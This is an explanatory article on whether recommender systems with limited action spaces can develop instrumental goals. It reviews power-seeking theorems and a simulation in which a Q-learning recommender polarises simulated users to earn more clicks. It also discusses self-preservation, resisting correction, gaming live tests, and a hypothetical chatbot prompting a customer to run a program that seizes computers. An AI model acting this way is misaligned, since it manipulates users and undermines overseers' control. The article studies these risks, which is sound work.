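# Generative and agentic recommender systems and the restricted-action-space argument

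## What a recommender chooses and how its action space is described

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a person from a collection too large to browse, such as videos on YouTube, films on Netflix or goods in an online shop. A classic recommender only picks existing items from a catalogue and puts them in order. Because its choices are so limited, some have argued that recommenders don't raise one family of worries about artificial intelligence, in which a system gathers resources or resists correction because doing so serves its objective. Newer recommenders also write replies, make content, operate other software and in some cases modify the recommender itself. Whether the argument still holds for each of these systems depends on exactly what that system can choose.

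### From a million videos to ten

Suppose a video service has one million videos, and one of its users, Ines, opens the app most evenings and sees ten recommendations in a column. Real services are larger. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) puts YouTube at roughly a billion users and a hundred million videos.

A service on that scale cannot run its most accurate model over every item each time somebody opens the app, so engineers arrange several models in a cascade, starting with those that need the least computation. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance Global E-Commerce Recommendation Foundation Team, 2026) describes the usual industrial arrangement. A retrieval stage takes thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion items, a light scoring model cuts those to hundreds, and a heavier model ranks the remainder, all within a few hundred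 milliseconds. The typical pipeline in *E2E-GRec* (2025) ends with a re-ranking step, where the operator adjusts the order for diversity, fairness and revenue.

Suppose retrieval narrows the million videos to 500 for Ines, and a ranking model orders those. The app shows her the top ten and logs which thumbnail she taps, how long she watches and when she leaves. Those logs become training data for the next version of the models. Engineers often call the scoring stage alone "the ranker". For the argument about power and resources, a wider definition is more useful, in which a ranker is any recommender whose only action is to choose and order items from a catalogue.

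### The decision problem

The standard formal description of such a service is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which each choice affects the situation where the next one takes place. It has five parts, which Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, spell out for media platforms:

- The *state* is what the service has on record when it chooses. One common version is a table of Ines's recent clicks, by category of video and by time window (the last hour, the last six hours, the last day).
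- The *action* is the item or list that the service shows. The action space is the set of all outputs the system can choose from at that step, which for this service means every ordered list of ten videos.
- The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Ines may watch the third video, a lesson on baking bread, or she may close the app.
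- The *reward* is a number that scores the result. Platforms usually take it from engagement, such as clicks, likes or minutes watched.
- The *discount factor*, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is the rule, usually learned, that maps what the system observes to an action. The best policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward from tonight's list, r₁ the reward from the next list, and so on. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking model in YouTube's production system in much the same terms, defining its state as the user's state plus the candidate videos and its action as the ranking order.

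The state is only a record, though, and it leaves out a good deal about Ines. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because he is interested in politics and the other because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, but they will probably respond differently to an article on federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's unrecorded interests and opinions. They draw a causal arrow to it from the recommendation, because what people watch and read can change what they care about. Some effects of an action may therefore never appear in the record, or may appear only later, through the user's behaviour.

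### Horizon

The horizon is how far into the future the rewards in that sum extend. With γ = 0, every term except the first vanishes, and the system is myopic. With γ = 0.9 per visit, a reward ten visits away counts for about a third of its full value (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Supervised click prediction is normally myopic. Engineers fit a model to logged data, the model estimates the chance that Ines clicks on each candidate, and the service sorts the candidates by that estimate. A contextual bandit also maximises the immediate reward, but it learns by trying options. It receives a reward only for the option it tried, and shifts towards whatever worked for similar users. Reinforcement learning also counts later rewards. Its algorithms estimate the value of showing a list tonight, including the value of the states that the list tends to lead to.

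These labels are a rough guide. A supervised model that predicts whether Ines will still subscribe in three months has a three-month horizon, and a reinforcement learner with γ = 0 is as myopic as any click predictor. Practice has also changed since 2019, when Ie and colleagues wrote that practical recommenders largely predicted the immediate response. Wang and colleagues describe a YouTube model that estimates the long-term value of a ranking, using a reward that engineers build from a whole viewing session.

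Changing a recommender's horizon can change what it recommends, even if its action space stays the same. Ie and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each user had a limited budget of time, better items used up the budget more slowly, and watching an item slightly shifted the user's interest in its topic. At each step, every version of the recommender chose three items from ten candidates. The myopic version produced about 4.5% more total engagement than random choice. The best version with γ = 1 produced about 9.7% more, largely because it recommended higher-quality items, which kept sessions going. The simulator was built so that planning ahead could increase engagement, and the size of the gain doesn't indicate how large it would be with real users.

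A longer horizon also allows for instrumental goals, which are outcomes an agent pursues because they help it obtain something else. For example, one person saving for a long trip and another saving to open a bakery both want money, though their ends differ. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective if it helps bring that objective about. Instrumental convergence is the further claim that many different final goals favour the same instrumental ones, such as resources or continued operation. If the video service's reward is the number of minutes Ines watches over a year, then getting her to turn on notifications tonight could be instrumental, because it would raise viewing later. A myopic system would assign this no value, since it earns no reward tonight. A system that can only order videos may be unable to do it whatever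 its horizon, because its actions are too limited.

### Counting actions

One way to compare action spaces is to count the actions in each. A service that recommends one video from a million has 10⁶ actions. If it recommends an ordered list of ten, it has 1,000,000 choices for the first slot, 999,999 for the second and so on, which gives about 10⁶⁰ possible lists. A recommender that answers in text has even more actions. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible replies of 200 tokens.

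By this measure, an ordinary ranker hardly has a restricted action space. The count also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The ranking stage alone receives 500 candidates, from which it can make only about 10²⁷ ordered lists of ten. That is 33 orders of magnitude fewer than when the system also includes the stage before it, though Ines sees the same list either way.

The number of possible lists measures how hard the actions are to learn about. No service could show every list even once. Ie and colleagues compared two methods in a simulation with only 1,140 possible lists. The method that treated each list as a separate action beat random choice by 2.2%, while the method that learned the value of individual items beat it by 6.3%. The first method also took roughly six times as long to train.

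The item-by-item method rests on two assumptions: that a user consumes at most one item from each list, and that the reward and the user's next state depend only on which item that was. The value of a list A in state s then breaks up into a sum over its items:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks item i from the list, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value of the user consuming it. An extra "null item" covers the case where the user picks nothing. Under these assumptions, all 10⁶⁰ lists affect Ines through one of 1,000,001 results, because she watches either one of the million videos or none. Ie and colleagues grant that this is a simplification, since a thumbnail that a user scrolls past may still make them somewhat curious, but most of the 10⁶⁰ lists still duplicate results available through other lists.

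Information theory has a measure for this, called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because owning it keeps an option available. Formally, empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe it as the logarithm of the effective number of different states the agent can bring about. In the deterministic examples of *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), measuring empowerment amounts to counting distinguishable trajectories instead of actions.

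Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect. Its empowerment is zero. If 99 actions have one effect and the last has another, its empowerment is log 2, the same as for an agent with two actions that have different effects. Their other example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has the same six actions in every position, so it has 216 possible sequences of three actions, but the effective number of different results ranges from about 5 to about 16 across the positions they plot. The number is higher near a waiting passenger because the pick-up action has an effect there.

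By the same arithmetic, choosing one of 10⁶⁰ lists for Ines takes about 199 bits of information. If the list affects her only through the video she watches, at most 20 of those bits have any effect on her, and none do if her phone is in another room and she never sees the list.

### Size, reach and duration

Empowerment corrects the count, but it treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. Showing one cat video or another counts as two outcomes, just as keeping or deleting Ines's account does. Turner and colleagues instead define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they report situations where this definition matches intuition and empowerment does not. Neither measure is enough for recommenders, where the practical questions are what an output can change and for how long. So it helps to distinguish the size of an action space, its reach and how long its effects last.

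The size of an action space is the number of actions in it. Its reach is what those actions can change in the world, including which actions the system can take later. A large action space can have less reach than a small one. For example, a program attached to the video service might have a single yes-or-no output that decides whether a new definition of reward goes live. It has only two actions, but its choice affects every list that Ines and everyone else will see from then on. The ranker has 10⁶⁰ actions, and none of them has a comparable effect. In the model that Ie and colleagues use, the catalogue is fixed and every list is available in every state, so what the service shows Ines today can change her but cannot enlarge what it is able to show her tomorrow.

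The same problem is worse for text. Nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another. A few do things that a list of videos can't, such as making a false claim about a video or asking Ines about her health. The exponent doesn't measure how many of these replies there are or how much they matter.

Duration is how long the effects last. A thumbnail may hold Ines's attention for a second, while the bread lesson may start a hobby that lasts for years. Her click on the lesson also stays in the logs, where it can shape later versions of the model. Small effects can add up if they last, so the combined effect of watching one video an evening for a month depends on how much of each evening's effect persists into the next.

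Duration is easy to confuse with horizon, which is part of the objective. A system with a short horizon can still have a lasting influence on a user. A myopic ranker may show Ines the bread lesson because she is likely to click on it tonight, and she may take up the hobby even though the ranker's reward did not depend on it. Lasting influence therefore does not show that a system was optimising for it. Conversely, a system with a year-long horizon may only have outputs whose effects fade within an hour.

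### The designs and their outputs

Recommenders now differ considerably in what they output. Generative retrieval still outputs catalogue items but identifies them by semantic IDs, which are short sequences of codes. In *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) contrast the single-shot ranker with an agent that works in a loop, choosing at each turn whether to retrieve, rank, recommend, ask the user something, explain, or call an outside tool. The agents that Wang and colleagues run at YouTube output changes to the system that addresses users, and do not address users themselves.

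| Design | What it outputs |
|---|---|
| Ranker | An ordered list of items from the catalogue |
| Generative retrieval | The semantic ID of a catalogue item, one code at a time |
| Conversational recommender | Free text to the user, along with named items |
| Content-generating recommender | A new or edited item, such as a video, a title or a thumbnail |
| Tool-using agent | Calls to other software and entries in a memory, as well as questions, lists and explanations |
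| Agent that reconfigures the recommender | Changes to the ranking model's training method, architecture or reward code, and a choice of which changes to try on live users |

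## The argument that a restricted action space prevents instrumental goals

The restricted-action-space argument is that a system with few or weak actions won't form dangerous instrumental goals, because it has no means to pursue them. It responds to a claim first made about machines far more capable than a recommender.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need a separate desire for survival or power to do this. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) derives each behaviour from the goal of playing chess. A robot that is switched off plays no more games, so it would rate any action that allows this very low. More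 space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal. The robot would also protect its utility function, the formula it uses to rank outcomes, because with a different formula it would pursue something else. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a mild example, in which the robot resists an engineer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

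The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claims that it holds for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals. He thinks "drive" is a misleading word for this. Most people fill out their tax returns because failing to would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

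Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future and who could help achieve it by continuing to exist. A myopic click predictor has no such goal, so the restricted-action-space argument matters mainly for recommenders with long horizons. Bostrom also notes that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, but would have more reason to protect its goals.

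The phrase "wide range of situations" also matters, because a robot can break into another machine only if some output of the robot reaches that machine, and a program that prints chess moves on a screen may have no such output. If designers stopped a system from editing its own code, Omohundro expects it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden computation. But the system could build that program only if its outputs allowed it to. According to the restricted-action-space argument, some systems have no outputs that would get them around such a barrier, so intelligence would not help them do it.

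### Goals and search spaces

The closest published statement of the argument concerns chess and appears in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), an unsigned blog post from the European-funded research project Responsible Intelligent Systems. Programmers define a chess program's search space, the set of possibilities it explores, as the game of chess. According to the post, the program's goal has meaning only relative to that space, so stealing computing power is not an option for it, however much computing power it already has. The post concedes that a wider search space would change this conclusion. For example, if somebody taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

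The post combines a claim about outputs with a claim about goals. The chess program can only produce moves, and winning depends only on positions on the board, so nothing off the board counts as better or worse. Only the claim about outputs also holds for the video service that Ines uses. The service can only list videos from a closed catalogue, but its reward is based on the minutes she watches. Those depend on her habits, her mood and whether she still has the app, so anything that changes her can change the reward. The chess program is safe because its programmers defined its goal entirely in terms of the board. Since a recommender's goal isn't limited in this way, somebody has to show that it can't do anything dangerous through lists of videos.

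*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes a more cautious version of this argument, suggesting that a system with simple, easily achievable goals may gain little from more control over its surroundings. It predicts that power-seeking is more likely in agents that are free to pursue open-ended goals than in agents whose strategies are "highly restricted". This argument applies only partly to a recommender built to "maximize minutes watched". Its strategies are restricted, but its goal is open-ended because there are always more minutes to gain.

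People often call recommenders "narrow", which doesn't distinguish a narrow goal from a narrow choice of actions. Omohundro's robot has a narrow goal but a wide choice of actions. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews Eric Drexler's proposal that very capable AI may arrive as a collection of narrow, task-specific systems instead of general agents. A narrow task limits what such a system is for, but it limits how the system can pursue that task only if its outputs are narrow too.

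### The premises

Nobody seems to have set out the argument in full for recommenders, so the version below is a reconstruction. Premise 1 follows from the usual meaning of instrumental value. Premises 2 and 3 apply the Responsible Intelligent Systems post's point about search spaces to lists of items. The argument's stronger conclusion depends on premise 5.

1. A system can pursue an outcome as a means to its objective only if some action available to it, now or later, can make that outcome more likely.
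2. A ranker's only actions are ordered lists of items from a catalogue.
3. No list or series of lists can make a ranker more likely to gain resources, keep running or avoid correction.
4. Therefore, a ranker will not pursue resources, self-preservation or resistance to correction. (This is the weak form of the argument.)
5. No list or series of lists can bring about any other dangerous outcome that would raise the ranker's later reward.
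6. Therefore, a ranker will form no dangerous instrumental goals at all. (This is the strong form.)

The strong form must include the word "dangerous" because a ranker with a long horizon can easily have harmless instrumental goals. For example, it might show Ines the first episode of a series tonight so that she watches the others next week.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two actions, a and b, by supposing that the system takes one of them and then follows the same rule afterwards. The objective favours a when

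V(πₐ | h) > V(π_b | h)

Here h is the history so far, πₐ and π_b are the two courses of action, and V is the expected value of everything that follows, according to some model of the environment. The comparison depends on the alternatives the system has. Suppose the video service would get more viewing from Ines if it had more servers, because its best model could then score 5,000 candidates instead of 500. If the chance of getting more servers is the same whichever list the ranker shows, their value gives it no reason to prefer one list to another.

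Premise 2 is true of rankers by definition, but not of every newer design.

Premise 3 isn't quite true as stated. Suppose engineers test two versions of a ranker on live users and keep the one that produces more viewing. Each version's lists then affect whether it keeps running. Usually this doesn't change what a version shows, because the lists that win the test are also the ones that earn the most reward. The winning lists could differ from the most rewarding ones if a version's objective included viewing after the test and it could gain by behaving differently during the test. To do this, a ranker would need a long horizon and some way of detecting the test.

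"Resources" also needs a narrow definition, because if Ines's attention counts as a resource, gathering resources is a ranker's whole job. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a future in which thousands of narrow advertising and engagement systems compete for people's money and attention, and nobody can easily remove them. He calls the scenario implausibly specific, but in it humanity loses control without any one system seizing a server or refusing to shut down. The weak form of the argument is defensible if "resources" means things like computing power, money and access to other systems, but it doesn't rule out the kind of scenario Turner describes.

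Premise 5 is a much stronger claim, because it also rules out user tampering, which means changing a user's preferences or opinions because doing so yields more reward later. Since videos can change people's interests, the fact that the outputs are lists isn't enough to establish premise 5.

### When more options are worth having

Researchers have also tried to prove when instrumental goals arise, and their conditions help to show what a restricted action space can prevent.

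In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide an agent's universe into regions. The actions open to the agent in each region depend on the resources it puts there. For example, an agent might have no effect on a distant region until it has what it needs to travel there. Extra resources never make the agent worse off in this model, since they only add to what it can do. They have positive value when the agent's best strategy includes an action it can't take without them. If the agent has the same actions available whatever resources it holds, those resources have no value to it.

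Their model also shows why an agent's indifference to something does little to protect it. Suppose an agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in some region. If the agent can collect resources there without any lasting loss, doing so will never lower its utility, and will raise it if the resources are useful elsewhere. By analogy, a reward based on minutes watched doesn't depend on how well Ines sleeps, but a recommender could increase that reward by getting her to watch videos when she would otherwise be asleep.

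Turner and colleagues ask a more general question: which actions are best for most of the goals an agent might have? They work with the Markov decision process described earlier, but leave the reward function open. They turn their notion of power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, into a formula for the POWER of a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V* is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting from s could obtain under R, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over where it started. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average reward per step.

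Suppose the video service can show Ines one of two lists tonight. The first is so full of clickbait that she permanently deletes her account. The second keeps her as a user, and later lists can lead her into any one of k lasting habits, such as watching baking lessons, football or the news. Assume that only the final outcome earns reward, and that the rewards for the k + 1 possible outcomes are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

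Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best one. Keeping Ines is optimal whenever the best outcome is among the k that remain open, so the probability is

k/(k + 1)

The probability that keeping the user is optimal is 1/2 when k = 1, 3/4 when k = 3, and 9/10 when k = 9. Keeping her is favoured only because it leaves more outcomes to choose from.

The same result holds without random draws. When k = 3, any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to an outcome that requires keeping Ines. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take a reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many rearrangements favour each action.

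POWER differs from the probability that an action is optimal, although the two numbers can coincide. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the closed account has a POWER of 1/2. The state where three habits are still open has a POWER of 3/4, because that is the average value of the largest of three draws. If all the rewards were squared, these figures would fall to 1/3 and 3/5, but the probability that keeping Ines is optimal would still be 3/4.

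The theorem generalises the example through a symmetry condition. Suppose the futures available after action a include a copy of those available after action b, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every b-future into an a-future. Under some further conditions on how the futures connect, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour a as favour b. If a also leaves open a worthwhile future that has no counterpart under b, the reverse does not hold in general. One version of the result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because it is usually a single state with no way out. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one fixed "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated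 to the game's score.

More POWER doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one route leads to a state that can reach three final outcomes, and another leads to a state that can reach only two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet the second route is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first route is a detour unless the third outcome has the highest reward.

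### A chatbot that sells

Whether a real system meets the theorem's conditions depends on what counts as a state. Alex Turner and a commenter called Ofer argued about this online, using the example of a sales chatbot.

Ofer first suggested that the state could be all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written so far. If that includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the chatbot can always write another message, and nothing that happens to the customer changes what it is able to write. The states then form a regular tree, in which every state leads to the same number of new states and branches never rejoin. For example, a chatbot that could only write "yes" or "no" would have two possible next messages after any conversation and four possible sequences of two messages. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, POWER is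 equal in every state. Turner agreed, and added that no instrumental convergence follows.

Ofer then gave a more realistic example, in which the customer is a person on Earth and the reward is the money this person pays over a long period. He argued that if some message would get the customer to run a program that takes over a great many computers and prevents anyone from interfering with the payments, an optimal chatbot will send it or do something at least as profitable. Turner replied that this shows what is optimal for one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. He also asked how people could threaten the chatbot, given that its text would keep appearing no matter what they did. Ofer answered that people could still stop what the text had started. For example, a bank might notice the fraud and shut down the compromised system while the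 chatbot kept writing.

Ofer also raised a mathematical objection. In any environment where most goals favour avoiding shutdown, adding a log of every action the agent has taken makes each history of actions a different state, even though the log affects nothing else. The environment becomes a regular tree, so POWER is equal everywhere. Ofer thought it absurd that adding a log could make instrumental convergence disappear.

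Turner accepted that instrumental convergence disappears for most goals over the enlarged set of states. Such goals can reward any sequence of log entries, so they favour no particular kind of behaviour. He expected the goals people actually give machines, which mostly concern the world, to keep favouring survival. He also pointed out that, unlike a security camera, this log has to keep recording an agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. Ofer wanted to weight reward functions by how likely people are to build systems that pursue them, with simple ones counting for more. Turner replied that POWER can use any such weighting, but he doubted that this one would bring convergence back. They agreed on how POWER behaves in a regular tree but disagreed about which goals should count.

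Their exchange yields a test of whether a recommender's actions can change which actions or outcomes are available later. For the ranker that serves Ines, they can change later outcomes but not later actions. Because the catalogue is fixed, the service could in principle keep composing the same lists after she deleted her account, much like the chatbot writing to a closed window. But those lists would all have the same result, so losing her would remove almost all of the outcomes the ranker could produce.

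So keeping users passes the test even for a plain ranker, provided its reward depends on what users do. Acquiring servers and blocking an engineer's correction do not, as long as premise 3 is roughly right. This is a weaker objection to the weak form of the argument than to the strong form.

Somebody might object that the test's result depends on how one counts outcomes. If the service records only whether Ines still has an account, then k = 1 and the probability is 1/2. If it distinguishes nine kinds of viewer, the probability is 9/10, though Ines is no different. Turner had answered the same objection about Pac-Man, where a critic might count "game over" as an astronomical number of separate states and conclude that most goals favour dying. He said that this is a false claim about how the program represents the game, and that once engineers have fixed what a system observes and outputs,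 the way the environment works determines the rest. Another commenter replied that choosing those inputs and outputs is a matter of judgement. Both points seem right for a recommender, since engineers make that choice and anyone can then look up what they chose.

A system may also never discover an outcome that is available to it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five final outcomes and 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. Two outcomes on the left are easy to reach. There are three on the right, but two of them each require one exact action. An agent that knows everything has more options on the right, but one that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more options on the left. Similarly, the message in Ofer's example might exist among the possible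 replies, but a chatbot trained on ordinary sales conversations might never come across it. The same reasoning applies to a rare sequence of videos with a drastic effect on Ines.

### Most goals and this system's goal

The fraction k/(k + 1) describes a range of possible goals, but engineers don't pick a recommender's reward at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Once the reward is known, the question is what it favours.

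The answer can differ sharply from the fraction, and someone who knew only k would be misled in both of the following cases. If the service earns reward for each minute that Ines watches over the next year, losing her tonight means earning nothing from then on, so keeping her is at least as good whether she could settle into three habits or only one. If the service instead earns a single reward when Ines says she has found what she needed and closes her account, losing her in that way is the best possible result, even if keeping her would leave nine other outcomes open.

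*Agent Incentives* (2021) provides a method for analysing one stated objective at a time. It defines an instrumental control incentive as present when the best policy for that objective would gain by influencing a particular variable, and shows how to use a diagram of causes and effects to tell whether there is one. One of its examples is a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks, though its designers would prefer it not to manipulate users' opinions to get them. The analysis does not depend on whether other objectives would also favour changing opinions.

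Even if an objective creates an incentive, the trained system may not act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as an empirical question, separate from whether the incentive exists. The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable environments, but a recommender isn't optimal and can't observe everything that matters about its users. Turner later extended the results to a broad class of decision procedures that needn't be optimal, so a recommender's lack of optimality is less reassuring. Philosophers have also questioned the general thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but perhaps little predictive use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds on Dmitri Gallow's argument that it needs more substantive assumptions about what agents want.

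These distinctions matter more for the strong form of the argument than for the weak form. Resources, survival and freedom from correction are the standard examples of things that would help with most goals. If they would not help with most goals in a ranker's environment, that is relevant to the weak form. The strong form also has to exclude dangerous outcomes that help with only one goal. Suppose Ines would watch more next year if she became angrier about politics. Under most possible reward functions, her anger might have no effect on the reward, or calming her might increase it. A ranker rewarded for minutes watched would still have an incentive to make her angrier, if its lists could do it.

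## Influence on users through a fixed catalogue

The strong form of the argument fails if a ranker can raise its later reward by changing its users in a dangerous way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that a recommender trained to maximise clicks may learn to make people more predictable instead of learning what they already like.

The service does not benefit from predictability alone, though. If Ines ignored every video, it could predict her behaviour perfectly and still get no clicks. It gains only if she reliably clicks on something in the catalogue. Suppose she clicks on half of the baking videos and half of the football videos she sees. A ranker that changed her tastes so that she clicked on nine in ten baking videos and no football videos would get more clicks by showing her baking videos, although she would enjoy fewer kinds of video.

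A recommender could get the same benefit without influencing what anyone wants or believes, by attracting more people who are easy to recommend for. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit David Krueger and colleagues with describing both possibilities, changing users and attracting different ones.

### From a recommendation to an opinion to a click

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. A dashed arrow into a square marks something the system can observe when it decides.

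*Agent Incentives* draws its click-maximising recommender with a square for the choice of posts, a circle for the user's opinion and a diamond for clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that suit them. Another runs from posts to opinion, because posts can change what people think, and a third runs from opinion to clicks, because people's opinions affect what they click on.

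In the diagram, there can be an instrumental control incentive on any circle that lies on a path from a decision to a reward, as the user's opinion does. A circle for the weather would not be on such a path, even if Ines watches more on rainy evenings, because posts don't affect the weather.

*Agent Incentives* uses a hypothetical to separate a post's direct effect on clicks from its effect through the user's opinions. In Ines's case, the question is how likely she would be to click on an ordinary post, such as the bread lesson, if she held the opinions that a different post would have given her. If the probability is 0.3 with her present opinions and 0.4 with the altered ones, the extra 0.1 comes entirely through her opinions, because the post she sees is the same in both cases.

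That diagram treats a whole series of posts as one decision. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw each recommendation separately, which shows where the horizon matters. Their variable for the user's unrecorded interests and opinions is θ, and one path through it runs as follows:

tonight's recommendation → θ tomorrow → the record after tomorrow's recommendation → tomorrow's reward

They regard paths that run only through the service's record as harmless, because the designers want the system to fill that record with successful recommendations. They worry about the path through θ. A myopic system has no incentive to use that path, because it optimizes only today's reward and the path affects tomorrow's.

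An instrumental goal is possible only if the diagram contains a path for it, but a path doesn't guarantee one. Videos might have no effect on Ines's opinions, or might change them in a way that makes her click less.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish tampering that an algorithm could learn from tampering that it has learned. User tampering is "learnable" if the system has an instrumental goal to affect θ. The algorithm "exploits" it if, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

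### Why this is not reward tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that changing Ines alters the transition function rather than tampering with the reward function, even though her clicks determine the reward. After she changes, the same video has a different chance of leading to a click, but the formula for the reward, such as one point per click, stays the same.

Tampering with the reward function would mean changing the formula that computes the reward, for instance by altering the logging code so that every thumbnail displayed counted as a click. A ranker that can only output lists of videos can't do this, but it may still be able to increase its reward by changing its users.

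The distinction also affects which remedies could work. Researchers had already proposed several designs for agents that would not tamper with their reward functions, but most assume that the hidden quantity at risk has no influence on what the agent observes next. That assumption fails in a recommender, where the hidden quantity is the user's interests and the next observation is whether the user clicked. If interests had no influence on clicks, the service could never learn what to recommend.

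One proposal avoids this assumption by rewarding the ranker according to a model of what Ines liked at the start, regardless of what she clicks on later. That removes the incentive to change her preferences, but if she became interested in politics for her own reasons, the service would keep recommending videos as if she hadn't.

### A recommender with three actions

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their analysis on a simulated recommender with only three actions. At each step, it recommends an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. An episode lasts 30 steps and each click earns one point. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts for almost as much as one at the start.

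Each simulated user has three click probabilities, one for each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender has no access to these numbers. Its state consists of six counts, which record how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user clicked.

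One rule makes tampering possible. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. This happens whether or not the user clicks. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and nothing changes a centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probabilities at 0.75, because they thought it unrealistic for someone to click on everything from one side. (The formula in their appendix has a cap of 1.)

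Polarising a user can earn more clicks overall. Suppose the strong left user's type is already clear and the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles would earn only 0.7 clicks, but they would push the probability for left-wing articles up to the cap, since 0.4 × 1.1⁷ ≈ 0.78. The other 23 articles would then earn about 17.3 clicks, for a total of 18.

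If each opposing article raised the probability by only 2%, the best plan would be to recommend left-wing articles from the start. Recommending a single opposing article at the first step is worthwhile only if its effect exceeds about 2.6%. With five steps left, that threshold rises to about 19%. Whether tampering is worthwhile therefore depends on how strongly each article affects the user and how much time remains to benefit from the change.

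Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates as results come in. The six counts allow just under two million states, few enough for a table. Industrial systems usually replace the table with a neural network, but the tabular method provably converges on the best policy. If tampering was the best policy, tabular Q-learning would eventually find it, whereas a neural network might have settled on a harmless policy by chance.

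Each training episode used one of the five users, picked at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user and recorded how often the policy chose each source at each step. With the two left-wing users, the policy recommended mostly left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode, and the users' responses helped reveal which kind of user it had. In the second quarter it switched mainly to right-wing articles, which these users were unlikely to click on. In the second half it recommended mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often.

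Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right reversed, while the centrist got recommendations that matched their initial preferences. The policy used similar strategies when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on users who weren't part of its training, including an "extremely left" user with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.05 chance for each of the other sources.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two simpler recommenders. One picked sources at random throughout. The other, modelled on a bandit algorithm, picked at random for ten steps and then always used the source with the best click rate so far. The bandit-style recommender earned about as much reward as the learned policy without relying on polarising users. They consider this a further cause for concern, because repeated training runs still converged on the polarising policy.

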